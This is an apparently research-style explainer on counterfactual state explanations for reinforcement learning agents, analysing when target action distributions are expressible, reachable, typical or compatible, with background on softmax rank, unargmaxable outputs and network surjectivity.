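# Realistic Action Distributions in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Agents

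## Action distributions and counterfactual states

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by describing a similar case in which the decision would have been different. For example, if a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant might learn that the same application with a somewhat higher income would have succeeded. The decision-maker can also be a reinforcement learning agent, a program that has learned by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can in some environment, such as a video game. Most such agents now choose their actions with a neural network, and nobody can tell why an agent made a choice by reading the network's millions of weights.

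In the Atari game Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and trades fire with approaching aliens. Suppose a trained agent moves left and shoots, and someone watching wants to know why it didn't move right. One possible answer is a second screenshot, identical except that one alien is missing, in which the agent would have moved right. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives this example. The viewer learns from it that the missing alien played a part in the agent's decision.

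*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from Pacman. The agent doesn't take the fastest route to a pill in the top right corner. It could be avoiding a ghost, or it could have failed to find the shortest path. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and Pacman heads right, straight for the pill, which suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

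Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, frame the general question as how an input x could change so that a model that gave output y would give y' instead. For an agent, the input is the *state* s (in an Atari game, the image on the screen) and the output is an action a. The *counterfactual action* a' is the action the explanation is about, which the agent did not choose ("move right" in the Space Invaders case). A *counterfactual state* s' is a minimally changed version of s in which the agent would choose a'. The change should be minimal because, if the second screenshot also had fresh barriers and four more aliens missing, the viewer couldn't tell which of the changes made the difference.

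This is still a small field. Saulières (2025) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found only five that explain an action with a counterfactual state. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) add in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* that such methods have so far been tested only in simple environments like Atari games and gridworlds (small worlds made of squares), though they try four of them on a simulated bike-sharing network. The first method of this kind for agents was Counterfactual State Explanations (CSE). Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) published an early version in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, and the 2021 paper gives the full account.

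### From screen to action distribution

CSE needs access to the agent's policy network, the neural network that turns a state into a choice of action. It splits that network in two near the end.

The first part, A, contains almost all of the network. In the 2021 experiments, its input is the last four frames of the game, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. Four convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) and one further layer turn these frames into a vector of 256 numbers. This vector is the *latent state*, z = A(s), and it holds the information from the screen that the agent uses to choose its next action.

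The second part, π, is tiny by comparison. It turns z into an *action distribution* π(z), a list with one probability for each available action. First a linear layer computes a score for every action a, by multiplying each entry of z by a learned weight, adding up the results and adding a constant:

score(a) = w(a) · z + b(a)

Then a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides by the total, which makes the values add up to 1:

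π(z, a) = exp(score(a)) / Σ exp(score(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b

Suppose an agent has three actions, left, right and shoot, whose scores on the current screen are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the action distribution, which is 0.67 for left, 0.24 for right and 0.09 for shoot. CSE counts the most probable action as the agent's choice, so this agent goes left.

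The whole agent is then π(A(s)), where A maps the screen s to a latent state and π maps that state to an action distribution. (The agents in these experiments also output an estimate of how well the game is going, which CSE does not use.) A counterfactual state in which the agent goes right is a screen s' that is close to s and for which "right" has the highest probability in π(A(s')).

### Why generate a screen at all?

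The first of two more obvious ways to find such a screen is to search recorded games. Researchers let the agent play for a long time, store every frame with the action the agent took, and search for the most similar frame in which it moved right. Every stored frame is real because the game produced it. But Olson and colleagues searched 25 million stored frames and still did not always find a close match. Sometimes the best available frame had many more or many fewer aliens, or came from just after the game had restarted, so comparing the two screens explained very little.

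The second approach is to adjust the pixels of the original screen until the agent chooses a different action. Neural networks are sensitive to changes that mean nothing to a person, so this can succeed without producing a useful image. When Olson and colleagues applied an existing technique of this kind, the Contrastive Explanations Method, the images were either identical to the original or full of "snow", even after an extensive search for better settings.

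CSE trains a network to draw the new screen. It aims to separate a frame into two parts, what the agent is inclined to do and everything else, and then rebuild the frame with the first part changed. The first part is the action distribution π(A(s)), which the agent already supplies, so it doesn't need to be learned. The second part comes from an *encoder*, E, a network that compresses the current colour frame into just 16 numbers, written E(s). A *generator*, G, takes both parts and draws a frame.

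The generator G needs both of its inputs. When Olson and colleagues gave a generator only the action distribution, it redrew even the original frame extremely poorly. This is unsurprising, since Space Invaders has six actions, and six probabilities cannot record where all the aliens are.

The training material comes from the agent's own play. In the 2021 version the agent plays 25 million steps, with a random move one time in five so that it visits a wider range of situations, and each frame goes into the dataset together with the agent's action distribution for it. E and G then practise rebuilding those frames. Their loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the squared difference between the rebuilt frame and the original, averaged over the N frames in the dataset:

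L_AE = (1/N) Σ ‖G(E(s), π(A(s))) − s‖²

A bullet in Space Invaders covers a handful of pixels and the background covers thousands, so a network can achieve a low value of this loss by getting the background slightly more right and leaving out the bullets. Olson and colleagues therefore stop rewarding improvements on any pixel already within about 2 of its correct value, on a scale of 0 to 255, which focuses training on the small, hard objects. This helps, although bullets still occasionally disappear.

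### Making the generator use the action distribution

A deeper problem with training on reconstruction alone is that G learns to ignore the action distribution, which would defeat the purpose of conditioning on it. L_AE doesn't penalize this. The action distribution is computed from the frame, so it contains nothing that E(s) couldn't also carry, and the easiest solution is for E to encode everything in its 16 numbers and for G to rely on those. Changing the action distribution given to G would then leave the picture the same.

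The cure is to make E(s) useless for predicting the action. If the encoder throws away the aspects of the frame that inform the agent's choice, then G can only get them back from π(A(s)), and it has to start paying attention to that input. CSE enforces this with a third network, the *discriminator* D, which looks at E(s) and tries to guess the agent's action distribution. Its loss is the squared error of the guess:

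L_D = (1/N) Σ ‖D(E(s)) − π(A(s))‖²

The encoder gets an opposing task, which is to leave D as uncertain as possible. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the actions. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and falls to zero when one action has all the probability. (For the three-action agent above, the distribution 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 has an entropy of 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10.) Since training makes losses small and the encoder should make entropy large, the entropy enters with a minus sign:

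L_Adv = (λ/N) Σ −H(D(E(s)))

In the 2019 paper, E and G together reduce the first loss, D reduces the second and E reduces the third. E and D are therefore trained against each other, as in the generative adversarial networks that popularised this style of training. As D gets better at detecting traces of the action in E(s), E has to remove them more thoroughly.

CSE uses high entropy in the predictions of the discriminator D as a proxy for an encoding free of action information. These goals are related but not quite the same. Entropy is highest when D guesses uniformly, but a discriminator with no information would do best by always guessing the agent's average action distribution, which is usually not uniform because agents use some actions much more than others.

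The weight λ sets how much the third loss counts relative to the first. If λ is too low, E(s) keeps most of the action information, G barely relies on the action distribution, and a new distribution produces changes that a viewer can hardly see. If λ is too high, the encoder discards so much information that G can't rebuild a proper frame, and the results are distorted. Olson and colleagues used 20 in 2019 and 50 for most agents in 2021. For one agent, which they had deliberately made blind to its own ship, they raised it to 100 to get changes that people would notice. They chose λ by looking at the pictures, and report that a fairly wide range of values gives decent ones. The amount of change a viewer sees in a counterfactual state therefore depends on both λ and the agent.

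The idea of removing information from the code and then giving it to the decoder separately comes from *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to portraits. The training photographs carry labels such as "glasses" or "no glasses". An encoder compresses the face, a decoder rebuilds it from the compressed version and the labels, and a discriminator tries to recover the labels from the compressed version alone. The same failure occurs without the discriminator, as the decoder ignores the labels and changing them does nothing. The discriminator's weight also involves the same trade-off, since too high a weight blurs the faces and too low a weight makes changing the labels less effective. Lample and colleagues had to start the weight at zero and raise it slowly over the first 500,000 training steps to keep the discriminator's influence from overwhelming the encoder.

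CSE also borrows from the portrait decoder by feeding the action distribution into every layer of G, not only the first, so that it is harder to ignore. The portrait encoder is trained to make the discriminator predict the opposite of a yes-or-no label, but an action distribution has no single opposite, so CSE trains its encoder to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible.

### The input somebody has to choose

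The discriminator is used only during training. To make a counterfactual state, CSE runs the original frame through E, keeps E(s) unchanged, and replaces π(A(s)) with a *target distribution*, another action distribution in which a' is more probable. G then generates a new frame from the two. Ideally, this frame differs from the original only in what affected the agent's decision.

Huber and colleagues point out that the generator's loss never directly requires the agent to choose the target action a' on the generated frame. The generator G only learns to reconstruct real frames from their actual action distributions. When G is given a different distribution, the method relies on the agent producing that distribution in response to the new frame, but does not enforce it.

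Someone also has to choose the different distribution. This is easy with portraits, because the user switches the label from "no glasses" to "glasses" and the training set is full of people with glasses. An agent's output allows far more choices. For the three-action agent, "right" is the most probable action under (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) and (0, 1, 0). The last of these is a *one-hot distribution*, which gives one action probability 1 and all the others 0. It is the most literal way to express "go right", and anyone building such a system would probably try it first.

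A target picked in this way may be something the agent would never output, and G then has to draw a screen for a situation that may not be possible in the game. Olson and colleagues raised this concern in 2019, and their remedy was to find the target with an additional network, a Wasserstein autoencoder. Huber and colleagues explain the problem most clearly, saying that an arbitrary action distribution is not a realistic output for the agent and so leads to unrealistic counterfactual states.

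## Which action distributions an agent can produce

An action distribution can be unrealistic for an agent in several ways. The last layer of the agent's network may be unable to output it. The layer may be able to output it, but no screen produces it. Some screen may produce it, but nothing like that screen comes up when the agent plays. Or the agent may output it often, but never on a screen like the one the explanation starts from.

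Neither Olson and colleagues nor Huber and colleagues separate these cases when they ask for realistic targets. The distinction matters because a target can pass one test and fail the next. The labels expressible, reachable, typical and compatible are this reference's own.

### A game with one latent number

Suppose an agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a screen to catch a falling ball. It has three actions, left, stay and right. Its latent state is a single number t, and its last layer computes the scores −t for left, 0 for stay and t for right. (The usual name for scores that go into a softmax is *logits*.) The softmax then gives

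p(left) = e^(−t) / Z,  p(stay) = 1 / Z,  p(right) = e^t / Z,  where Z = e^(−t) + 1 + e^t

If we multiply p(left) by p(right), the exponentials cancel and leave 1/Z², which is also the square of p(stay). So every distribution this agent outputs satisfies

p(stay)² = p(left) · p(right)

whatever is on the screen.

Someone might choose (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) as the target probabilities for left, stay and right, to find a situation where the agent is likely to move but equally likely to go either way. No such situation exists, because the square of 0.10 is 0.01, while 0.45 times 0.45 is about 0.20.

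"Stay" can never be the single most likely action either. Its probability is the geometric mean of the other two, so it can't exceed both. It peaks at 1/3, when t = 0 and all three actions are tied. If a user asks why this agent didn't stay put, the true answer is that it never prefers to and no counterfactual state exists, but a generator would still produce an image for that target.

The average of two action distributions that an agent can produce may be one that it can't produce. At t = 1.5 the agent outputs (0.039, 0.175, 0.786), and at t = −1.5 it outputs the same probabilities in reverse order. Their average is roughly (0.41, 0.18, 0.41), which doesn't satisfy the equation.

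### Four senses of "realistic"

To apply the definitions to this agent, we need to know how it computes t. Suppose the front part of the network, A, computes t as the number of pixels the ball is to the right of the paddle, divided by 10. The play area is 50 pixels wide.

A distribution p is *expressible* if π(z) = p for some latent state z, where z may be any vector of real numbers. This definition involves only the last layer, which places no limit on t. A probability of 0.99 for "right" requires t to be about 4.6, and 0.999 requires about 6.9, so both are expressible.

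An action distribution p is *reachable* if π(A(x)) = p for some input x of the kind the network takes. For CSE's Atari agent, that means any four frames of pixel values between 0 and 1, including static that would never appear in a game. The paddle and the ball can't be more than 50 pixels apart, so t stays between −5 and 5, and the probability of "right" never exceeds 0.993. A probability of 0.999 is therefore expressible but not reachable.

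Exactly 0.99 isn't reachable either. If positions are whole pixels, t moves in steps of 0.1, and t = 4.6 gives 0.98995. An Atari screen likewise has finitely many pixels and colours, so the agent has only finitely many possible outputs and misses almost every target slightly. In practice, "reachable" has to mean "reachable to within some small tolerance", and the two remaining definitions need the same tolerance.

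A distribution is *typical* if the agent outputs something close to it reasonably often in normal operation. More exactly, given a distance ε and a share δ, p is typical if the agent's action distribution is within ε of p on at least a share δ of its time steps. Suppose the paddle agent plays well enough to always keep the ball within 20 pixels of the paddle. Then t stays between −2 and 2, and the probability of "right" peaks near 0.87. A target of 0.99 is expressible, and reachable by putting the ball in one corner and the paddle in the other, but it isn't typical.

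This definition depends on what counts as normal. A paddle agent that made as many random moves as the agent in CSE's training games would sometimes fall further behind the ball. An action distribution could therefore be common in the recordings but rare when the agent plays undisturbed.

In the last sense, a distribution p is *compatible* with a screen s if the agent outputs p on some screen s' that the game can produce and that keeps whatever the explanation holds fixed about s. Suppose the paddle is against the right-hand wall, and the explanation may move the ball but not the paddle. The ball can't go past the wall, so t can't be positive. The distribution (0.039, 0.175, 0.786) is ordinary for this agent, but no position of the ball will produce it here.

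| Target (left, stay, right) | Expressible | Reachable | Typical | Compatible with a paddle at the right-hand wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) | no | no | no | no |
| (0.000001, 0.001, 0.999) | yes | no | no | no |
| (0.0001, 0.0099, 0.99) | yes | yes | no | no |
| (0.039, 0.175, 0.786) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (0.786, 0.175, 0.039) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each of the first three senses in the table is stricter than the one before, but a compatible distribution need not be typical. When the paddle is in the left-hand corner, the rare target of 0.99 for "right" is compatible, because the ball could be on the far side. A counterfactual state for that screen might properly show an unusual situation.

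For Atari agents, Olson and colleagues don't grade a counterfactual state by the probability the agent gives the counterfactual action there, because that probability can be high even for images that people can immediately tell didn't come from the game. A high probability on a generated image therefore proves only that some input yields the action distribution.

Olson and colleagues also show a failed example from Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine. The generator drew two submarines, although no frame in its training data had more than one. They attribute this to the generator's inputs, for which a submarine in each place was the best prediction. The encoding of the original frame probably implied one position and the target distribution another, which would make the target incompatible with the scene. But a generator can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target,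 so this example is weak evidence at most.

### How many dimensions the last layer needs

The paddle agent's trouble is that it has three actions and only one latent dimension. For an agent with m actions, it helps to look at differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing after the softmax. Taking action m as the reference, the formula for the last layer becomes

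log( p(a) / p(m) ) = (w(a) − w(m)) · z + b(a) − b(m),  for each of the other m − 1 actions a

If every probability in the target is above zero, the left-hand sides are m − 1 known numbers, and finding a latent state z that yields the target means solving m − 1 linear equations. When z can be any vector, every strictly positive distribution is expressible exactly when the m − 1 difference vectors w(a) − w(m) are linearly independent, that is, when the logit differences have rank m − 1.

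When the rank r is less than m − 1, the log-ratios fill only an r-dimensional flat slice of the (m − 1)-dimensional space, and the agent cannot produce a target whose log-ratios lie off that slice. For the paddle agent, m − 1 is 2 and r is 1, so its action distributions must satisfy p(stay)² = p(left) · p(right). *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) gives the same argument for models that fill in missing facts in a database.

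The constraint is serious for language models, whose "actions" are the tens of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments) they can output next. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, trained models with 49,152 tokens and at most 4,096 dimensions going into the last layer. Such a layer cannot produce most conceivable distributions over the tokens.

Atari agents are at the other extreme. CSE's agent has 256 latent dimensions, while Q\*bert has five actions and Space Invaders has six. For the rank to fall below 5 in Space Invaders, the weight vectors of the six actions would have to line up exactly in a 256-dimensional space. Random starting weights do this with probability zero, and training is unlikely to cause it, though anyone with the weights could check. So rank probably doesn't make targets unrealistic for this agent.

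A one-hot distribution isn't expressible for any agent with a softmax, because an exponential is never zero. This is a weak argument against one-hot targets, because if the logit differences have full rank, the last layer can output 0.999999 for one action and split the rest among the others. On a computer the difference can even disappear, since ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to exactly zero once its logit is about 100 below the highest. If one-hot targets do harm, the reason must lie in one of the other three senses.

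### Actions that can never come out on top

A counterfactual state only needs to give the counterfactual action the highest probability, so we can ask the easier question of whether each action can ever have the highest probability. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) studies this question for language and translation models, and calls an output *unargmaxable* if no latent state gives it the highest probability.

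We first ignore the constants b(a). An output is unargmaxable if its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the shape formed by stretching a rubber sheet around them. Such a vector is a weighted average of the other vectors. Scores are linear in the weights, so the output's score is the same weighted average of the other scores and can't exceed the largest of them. In the paddle game, the weights are −1, 0 and 1, and the weight for "stay" is 0, which lies between the other two.

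The constants can make such an action the most likely one, but they don't make every distribution expressible. If "stay" had a constant of 1, the logits would be (−t, 1, t), and "stay" would be the most likely action whenever t was between −1 and 1. The expressible distributions would still form a single curve, now with p(stay)² = e² · p(left) · p(right), and (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) isn't on this curve either.

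To find unargmaxable tokens in real models, Grivas and colleagues look for a latent state in which a given token outscores every other token. Each comparison is a linear inequality, so linear programming can find such a state or prove that none exists. Because this is slow for large vocabularies, they first run a quick search that starts from the token's own weight vector and corrects it against one competing token at a time. They use linear programming only for tokens where the quick search finds no such state.

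Grivas and colleagues tested 150 models and found unargmaxable tokens in 13, all translation models from a single family. The tokens were mostly rare junk, such as odd strings of characters, and the researchers didn't expect them to affect translation quality. They also report that a randomly initialised layer with 10,000 outputs and more than about 30 dimensions shouldn't have any unargmaxable outputs.

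With two latent dimensions and four outputs, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the outputs can occur. Every ranking can occur if the number of dimensions is at least one less than the number of outputs. An Atari agent with six actions therefore needs only five dimensions to produce every ranking, and CSE's agent has far more.

Later work on language models mostly points the same way:

- *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes a way to find unargmaxable tokens from a model's outputs alone, without its weights. The same idea would work for an agent, since the log-ratios from a long enough recording show which slice they fill.
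- Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough, with well-chosen weights, to give the top token any probability it could have as the top token, however many tokens there are. The construction puts the weight vectors at different points on a circle, so that none lies inside the hull of the others. It doesn't follow that training finds such weights.
- Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, consider even splits, in which k tokens share all the probability equally. A layer with well-chosen weights can represent every such split, in the limit, once the latent state has at least 2k dimensions.

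The target (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) is close to an even split between two actions. By the rank rule above, an agent with three actions needs just two dimensions to produce it, so the 2k figure matters mainly when there are many more actions than dimensions.

### What the screen allows

The rank argument lets z be any vector, and a real agent's z comes from a screen. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the network is a continuous function of them. A continuous function on a closed, bounded set is itself bounded, so for any given agent there is some number B that the gap between two logits never exceeds. The probability of the favourite action then satisfies

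p(a) ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) · e^(−B))

which is below 1. So no screen yields a one-hot distribution, and beyond some point no screen yields a near-one-hot distribution either.

How much this rules out depends entirely on B. With six actions, B = 5 gives a ceiling of 0.967, but B = 10 gives 0.9998, which is hardly a restriction. Olson and colleagues mention that the agent they had made blind to its own ship had very low entropy at the start of a game and higher entropy later. Its early distributions must have put nearly all the probability on a few actions, perhaps on just one. A near-one-hot target could therefore be normal for that agent in the opening seconds and atypical a minute later.

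Grivas and colleagues faced the same issue. When the last layer has bias terms, an output may score highest only within a limited region of latent space. If the rest of the network never produces a latent state in that region, the output is unargmaxable in practice. They assumed that every entry of the latent state lies between -100 and 100, and confirmed this for two of the models in which it mattered.

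For small last layers, we can determine which distributions are expressible with linear algebra, but determining which are reachable involves the whole network and is much harder. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) studies networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. It shows that deciding whether such a network can produce every output is NP-hard, even with two layers and a single output number, so no algorithm can do this efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. The paper also connects this problem to network verification, the task of proving that all inputs from some set lead to outputs in another set. Showing that a target is unreachable is a task of that kind.

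In practice, people can search for an input whose output is close to the target, for example by adjusting an input step by step. If the search succeeds, the target is reachable, but a failed search is very weak evidence that it is unreachable.

### Surjectivity

A function is *surjective* if every possible output has at least one input that yields it. If the front part of an agent's network were surjective onto the latent space, every expressible distribution would be reachable, and the first two senses would coincide. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that many modern architectures are surjective in this way. They are interested in safety, because a surjective model also has an input for every harmful output.

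The central theorem is about a building block called Pre-LayerNorm, common in transformers (the networks behind most language models). The block rescales its input x to a standard size, applies some function f, and adds the original input back:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Jiang and Haghtalab show that g is surjective for every continuous f. The rescaled input LN(x) is bounded, so the length of f(LN(x)) is at most some number M. For any target output y, the values of the function F(x) = y − f(LN(x)) are no longer than ‖y‖ + M, so F maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, F has a fixed point x\*, where x\* = y − f(LN(x\*)). Rearranging gives g(x\*) = y. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the result also holds for stacks of such blocks.

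Jiang and Haghtalab ask whether other building blocks are *almost always* surjective. This allows two kinds of exception. The property may fail for some settings of the weights, provided these settings have measure zero, meaning that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would land on them with probability zero. For the remaining weights, some outputs may be unreachable from any input, provided these outputs have measure zero among all outputs.

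Retention, a simplified form of the attention layer in transformers, passes this test. Ordinary softmax attention does not, and neither do two-layer networks with ReLU or the similar GeLU units. ReLUs never output a negative number, so if all the weights leading to some output are positive, that output can't fall below its constant term. The set of such weights doesn't have measure zero. Wrapping any of these architectures in a Pre-LayerNorm block makes it surjective, because the block adds its input back at the end.

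CSE's Atari agent is a plain stack of convolutional and fully connected layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even for an agent built from Pre-LayerNorm blocks, the theorem assumes that the input x can be any real vector, however large its norm. The proof relies on this because x\* differs from the target y by at most M, so x\* must have a very large norm when y does. Near-one-hot distributions need large gaps between logits, and large gaps need a latent vector with a large norm. If the inputs are bounded, as pixels are, the boundedness argument applies again and surjectivity fails.

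In one corollary, Jiang and Haghtalab consider a transformer that controls a walking robot, and prove that almost any sequence of actions can be produced by some sequence of observations. They suggest that such an input could be a video clip played to the robot. The proof doesn't establish this, because it lets each observation be an arbitrary vector, while readings from a camera or joint sensor have a limited range and are constrained by physics.

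They also tried the idea on GPT-2, an early language model. Using gradient descent to adjust the input vectors, they found inputs that made the model produce each of their 45 target sentences, at about ten seconds per token. Twenty of the targets came from newspaper articles published years after GPT-2 was trained, and the other 25 were strings of random words. However, the input vectors did not have to correspond to any text a user could type.

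The result reverses when the inputs must be real text, because there are only countably many prompts and so only countably many internal states that a model can reach from them. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that if researchers edit a model's internal state by adding a fixed vector to it, then almost surely no prompt produces exactly the edited state. Exactness matters here, as it did for the whole pixels in the paddle game. Much the same kind of network that is surjective over arbitrary vectors is therefore very far from surjective over text, so a claim that a distribution is reachable means little unless it states which inputs are allowed.

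Surjectivity does not show whether a distribution is typical, because it depends only on the network's weights, while typicality also depends on how often each input occurs. If the ball moves much faster, the same paddle agent will fall behind more often, and its typical distributions will change even though the network has not. Jiang and Haghtalab note that some outputs may require "large-norm or highly atypical inputs". Finding out whether a target is typical requires records of play. CSE's training data already contain the agent's action distributions, so one pass over the data is enough to count how many lie near a proposed target.

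## Why an arbitrary target distribution might give an unrealistic state

Olson and colleagues spend only a few sentences on the harm that a made-up action distribution could do. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. CSE's generator G learns only from real frames, each paired with the action distribution that the agent gave for it.
2. A one-hot or hand-edited distribution lies outside those pairs.
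3. A generator is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data.
4. So the frame that G draws from such a distribution may be unrealistic.

The wording of this conclusion has changed over the years. In 2019, Olson and colleagues wrote that they couldn't simply give the counterfactual action a probability of 1, as this "could result in unrepresentative/unrealistic images". In 2021, Olson and colleagues changed the last part to "unrepresentative and low fidelity images". This slightly changes the meaning, because a sharp screenshot is unrealistic if it shows something the rules of the game forbid, while "low fidelity" suggests a smeared or distorted picture. Both versions say "could", but in 2023 Huber and colleagues wrote that an arbitrary distribution "thus leads to" unrealistic states. They had no new evidence on this point, because they ran CSE only with its usual search for a target.

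### What the generator practises on

The claim about training follows from the definition of the reconstruction loss, which pairs each frame's encoding only with the agent's own action distribution for that frame.

Squared error also has a known best answer. For an encoding e and an action distribution p, the generator with the lowest possible loss outputs the average of the training frames that share both:

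G\*(e, p) = average of s over all frames with E(s) = e and π(A(s)) = p

If no training frame has this combination, the loss doesn't constrain G's output for it. The output then depends on how the network happens to generalize from similar cases.

The formula concerns the pair (e, p), which can be new even if e and p are each common. The paddle agent from the previous section often outputs (0.039, 0.175, 0.786) and often has its paddle against the right-hand wall, but never both at once.

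CSE's discriminator should in principle help with this, but it doesn't guarantee that a typical target will give G a familiar pair of encoding and action distribution. Statistical independence between the two would, because every common encoding would then occur with every common distribution. But the discriminator D minimises squared error, so its best prediction for an encoding is the *average* action distribution of the frames with that encoding, and the encoder only has to make this average uniform. Suppose one encoding always comes with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and another comes equally often with near-certainty of left, of stay and of right. The average is uniform in both cases, so the encoder gets a perfect score on both, even though combining the first encoding with a near-one-hot target gives G a pair it was never trained on.

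The encoder's output will also usually retain some information about the action, because some details needed to reconstruct the state help predict the action. For example, a paddle at the right-hand wall makes "right" unlikely. To make its output fully independent of the action, the encoder would have to discard the paddle's position, and G might then be unable to draw the paddle in the correct place.

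### How far outside is a one-hot target?

The training data never contains an exact one-hot distribution, but a generator is unlikely to produce very different states for action probabilities of 0.9999 and 1. The argument that a one-hot target gives an unrealistic state is therefore weak for an agent that is often nearly certain of its action. It is much stronger for an agent like the paddle player, which is never nearly certain in normal play.

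For such an agent, the one-hot target would also require G to extrapolate beyond the action distributions it was trained on, because a one-hot distribution is a corner of the set of all action distributions and no mixture of other distributions can equal it. A target that spreads its probability more evenly often lies between distributions that G was trained on, so G only has to interpolate.

Interpolation can work very well in portrait editing. Lample and colleagues trained their decoder only on labels of 0 or 1, then let users set any value in between. The faces changed gradually and still looked like faces, so an input isn't harmful just because it was absent from the training data. But the portrait decoder interpolated between the extremes it was trained on. With a one-hot target, CSE's generator often has the harder task of extrapolating from intermediate distributions to an extreme.

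### What generators do with unfamiliar inputs

Lample and colleagues also asked people whether images were real photographs or fakes. They compared portraits that the network had rebuilt with the original label against portraits it had rebuilt with a switched label. In a separate task, people judged which value of the label each portrait showed.

| Label | Rebuilt portraits judged real | Switched portraits judged real | Switched portraits in which people saw the new value |
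|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open or closed | 88.4% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| Glasses or none | 78.8% | 45.3% | 76.6% |
| Smile or none | 75.2% | 31.4% | 97.1% |

People judged around 90% of genuine photographs to be real, so the rebuilt portraits did fairly well. Switching the label made the portraits less convincing, and much less convincing for smiles. But "smile" and "no smile" are both ordinary labels. The only new element was the combination of a label with an encoding from a face that had the other label. A worse picture after a change of input therefore doesn't prove that the new input was unrealistic in itself.

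More visible changes gave less natural pictures. Three labels are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern would make sense, because a generator can always keep its pictures looking good by changing very little.

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) studies combinations directly. The researchers trained diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, on images of rooms that were empty or had a couch, a second object, or both. They then combined what a model had learned about couches with what it had learned about the second object to generate a room with both. In the hard version, less than 2% of the training images showed both objects.

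The results depended on the second object. When it was a framed painting, the model sometimes drew both objects, though often only one. When it was a coffee table, the model never drew both, and the images were severely warped. A couch and a painting hardly affect each other's pixels because the painting hangs on a wall, whereas a couch and a coffee table would take up the same space on the floor.

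Soiffer and colleagues traced the error more precisely in a test with two-dimensional data, where exact formulas exist for what the model should learn. In one setting with a target outside the training data, a model trained on 10,000 examples missed the target by a distance of 0.39. The distance was 0.11 when the exact formulas replaced the trained model, so most of the error came from what the model had failed to learn rather than from how the researchers combined its parts.

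This supports the premise that generators are unreliable outside their training data, and suggests when the problem is worst. If the action distribution and the encoding control separate parts of the screen, the generator might handle a new pair fairly well. In Space Invaders, those parts probably overlap a good deal, since the ship, the aliens and the bullets all matter to the agent and all have to appear in the picture. The comparison is loose, though, because CSE's generator isn't a diffusion model and receives both inputs at once instead of combining separately learned conditions. Soiffer and colleagues expect similar results only for standard conditional generators, and say this needs testing.

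The step from "unreliable" to "unrealistic" is weaker. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) found that flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, tends to produce plausible outputs even for nonsensical inputs. They gave pictures of clothing and Japanese characters to a model that turned handwritten digits into photographs of house numbers. The model's own likelihoods barely distinguished these pictures from real digits, scoring 0.53 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

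Tsakonas and colleagues' explanation is that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so an input somewhat outside the training data gives an output much like those for inputs inside it. They mention a version of the weather model FourCastNet that was trained without any cyclones of categories 3 to 5. When a category 5 storm is coming, it forecasts mild weather, which looks normal but is badly wrong.

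CSE could fail in the same way. Given a strange target, G might draw an ordinary screen on which the agent doesn't choose the counterfactual action. The screen would be realistic but explain nothing about that action. This failure is common even when CSE searches for realistic targets. Huber and colleagues found that only 17% to 28% of CSE's states, depending on the agent, made the agent choose the intended action. A realistic screen is therefore weak evidence that the target was good.

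### Editing the distribution by hand

The most direct evidence comes from the appendix of the 2021 paper, where Olson and colleagues report *ablations*, versions of CSE with some parts removed. Ablations 1 and 6 skip the search for a realistic target and edit the agent's action distribution by hand. They raise the counterfactual action's probability to 1.01 times that of the agent's original action, then divide all the probabilities by their new total so that they add up to 1.

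Suppose the agent's distribution over left, right and shoot is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and the counterfactual action is "right". The rule raises 0.30 to 0.505, and dividing by the new total of 1.205 gives about (0.415, 0.419, 0.166). "Right" is now narrowly the most probable action. The one-hot target would instead be (0, 1, 0).

These two targets lie on one line. Adding some amount c to one probability and dividing by 1 + c is the same as mixing the original distribution p with the one-hot distribution:

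p' = (1 − α) · p + α · (one-hot),  where α = c / (1 + c)

Here c is 0.505 − 0.30 = 0.205, so α is 0.17, and the hand-edited target is 17% of the way from the agent's own distribution to the one-hot distribution. A more confident agent needs a bigger edit, but c can never exceed 1.01, so α can never exceed about 0.50, or about halfway to the one-hot distribution.

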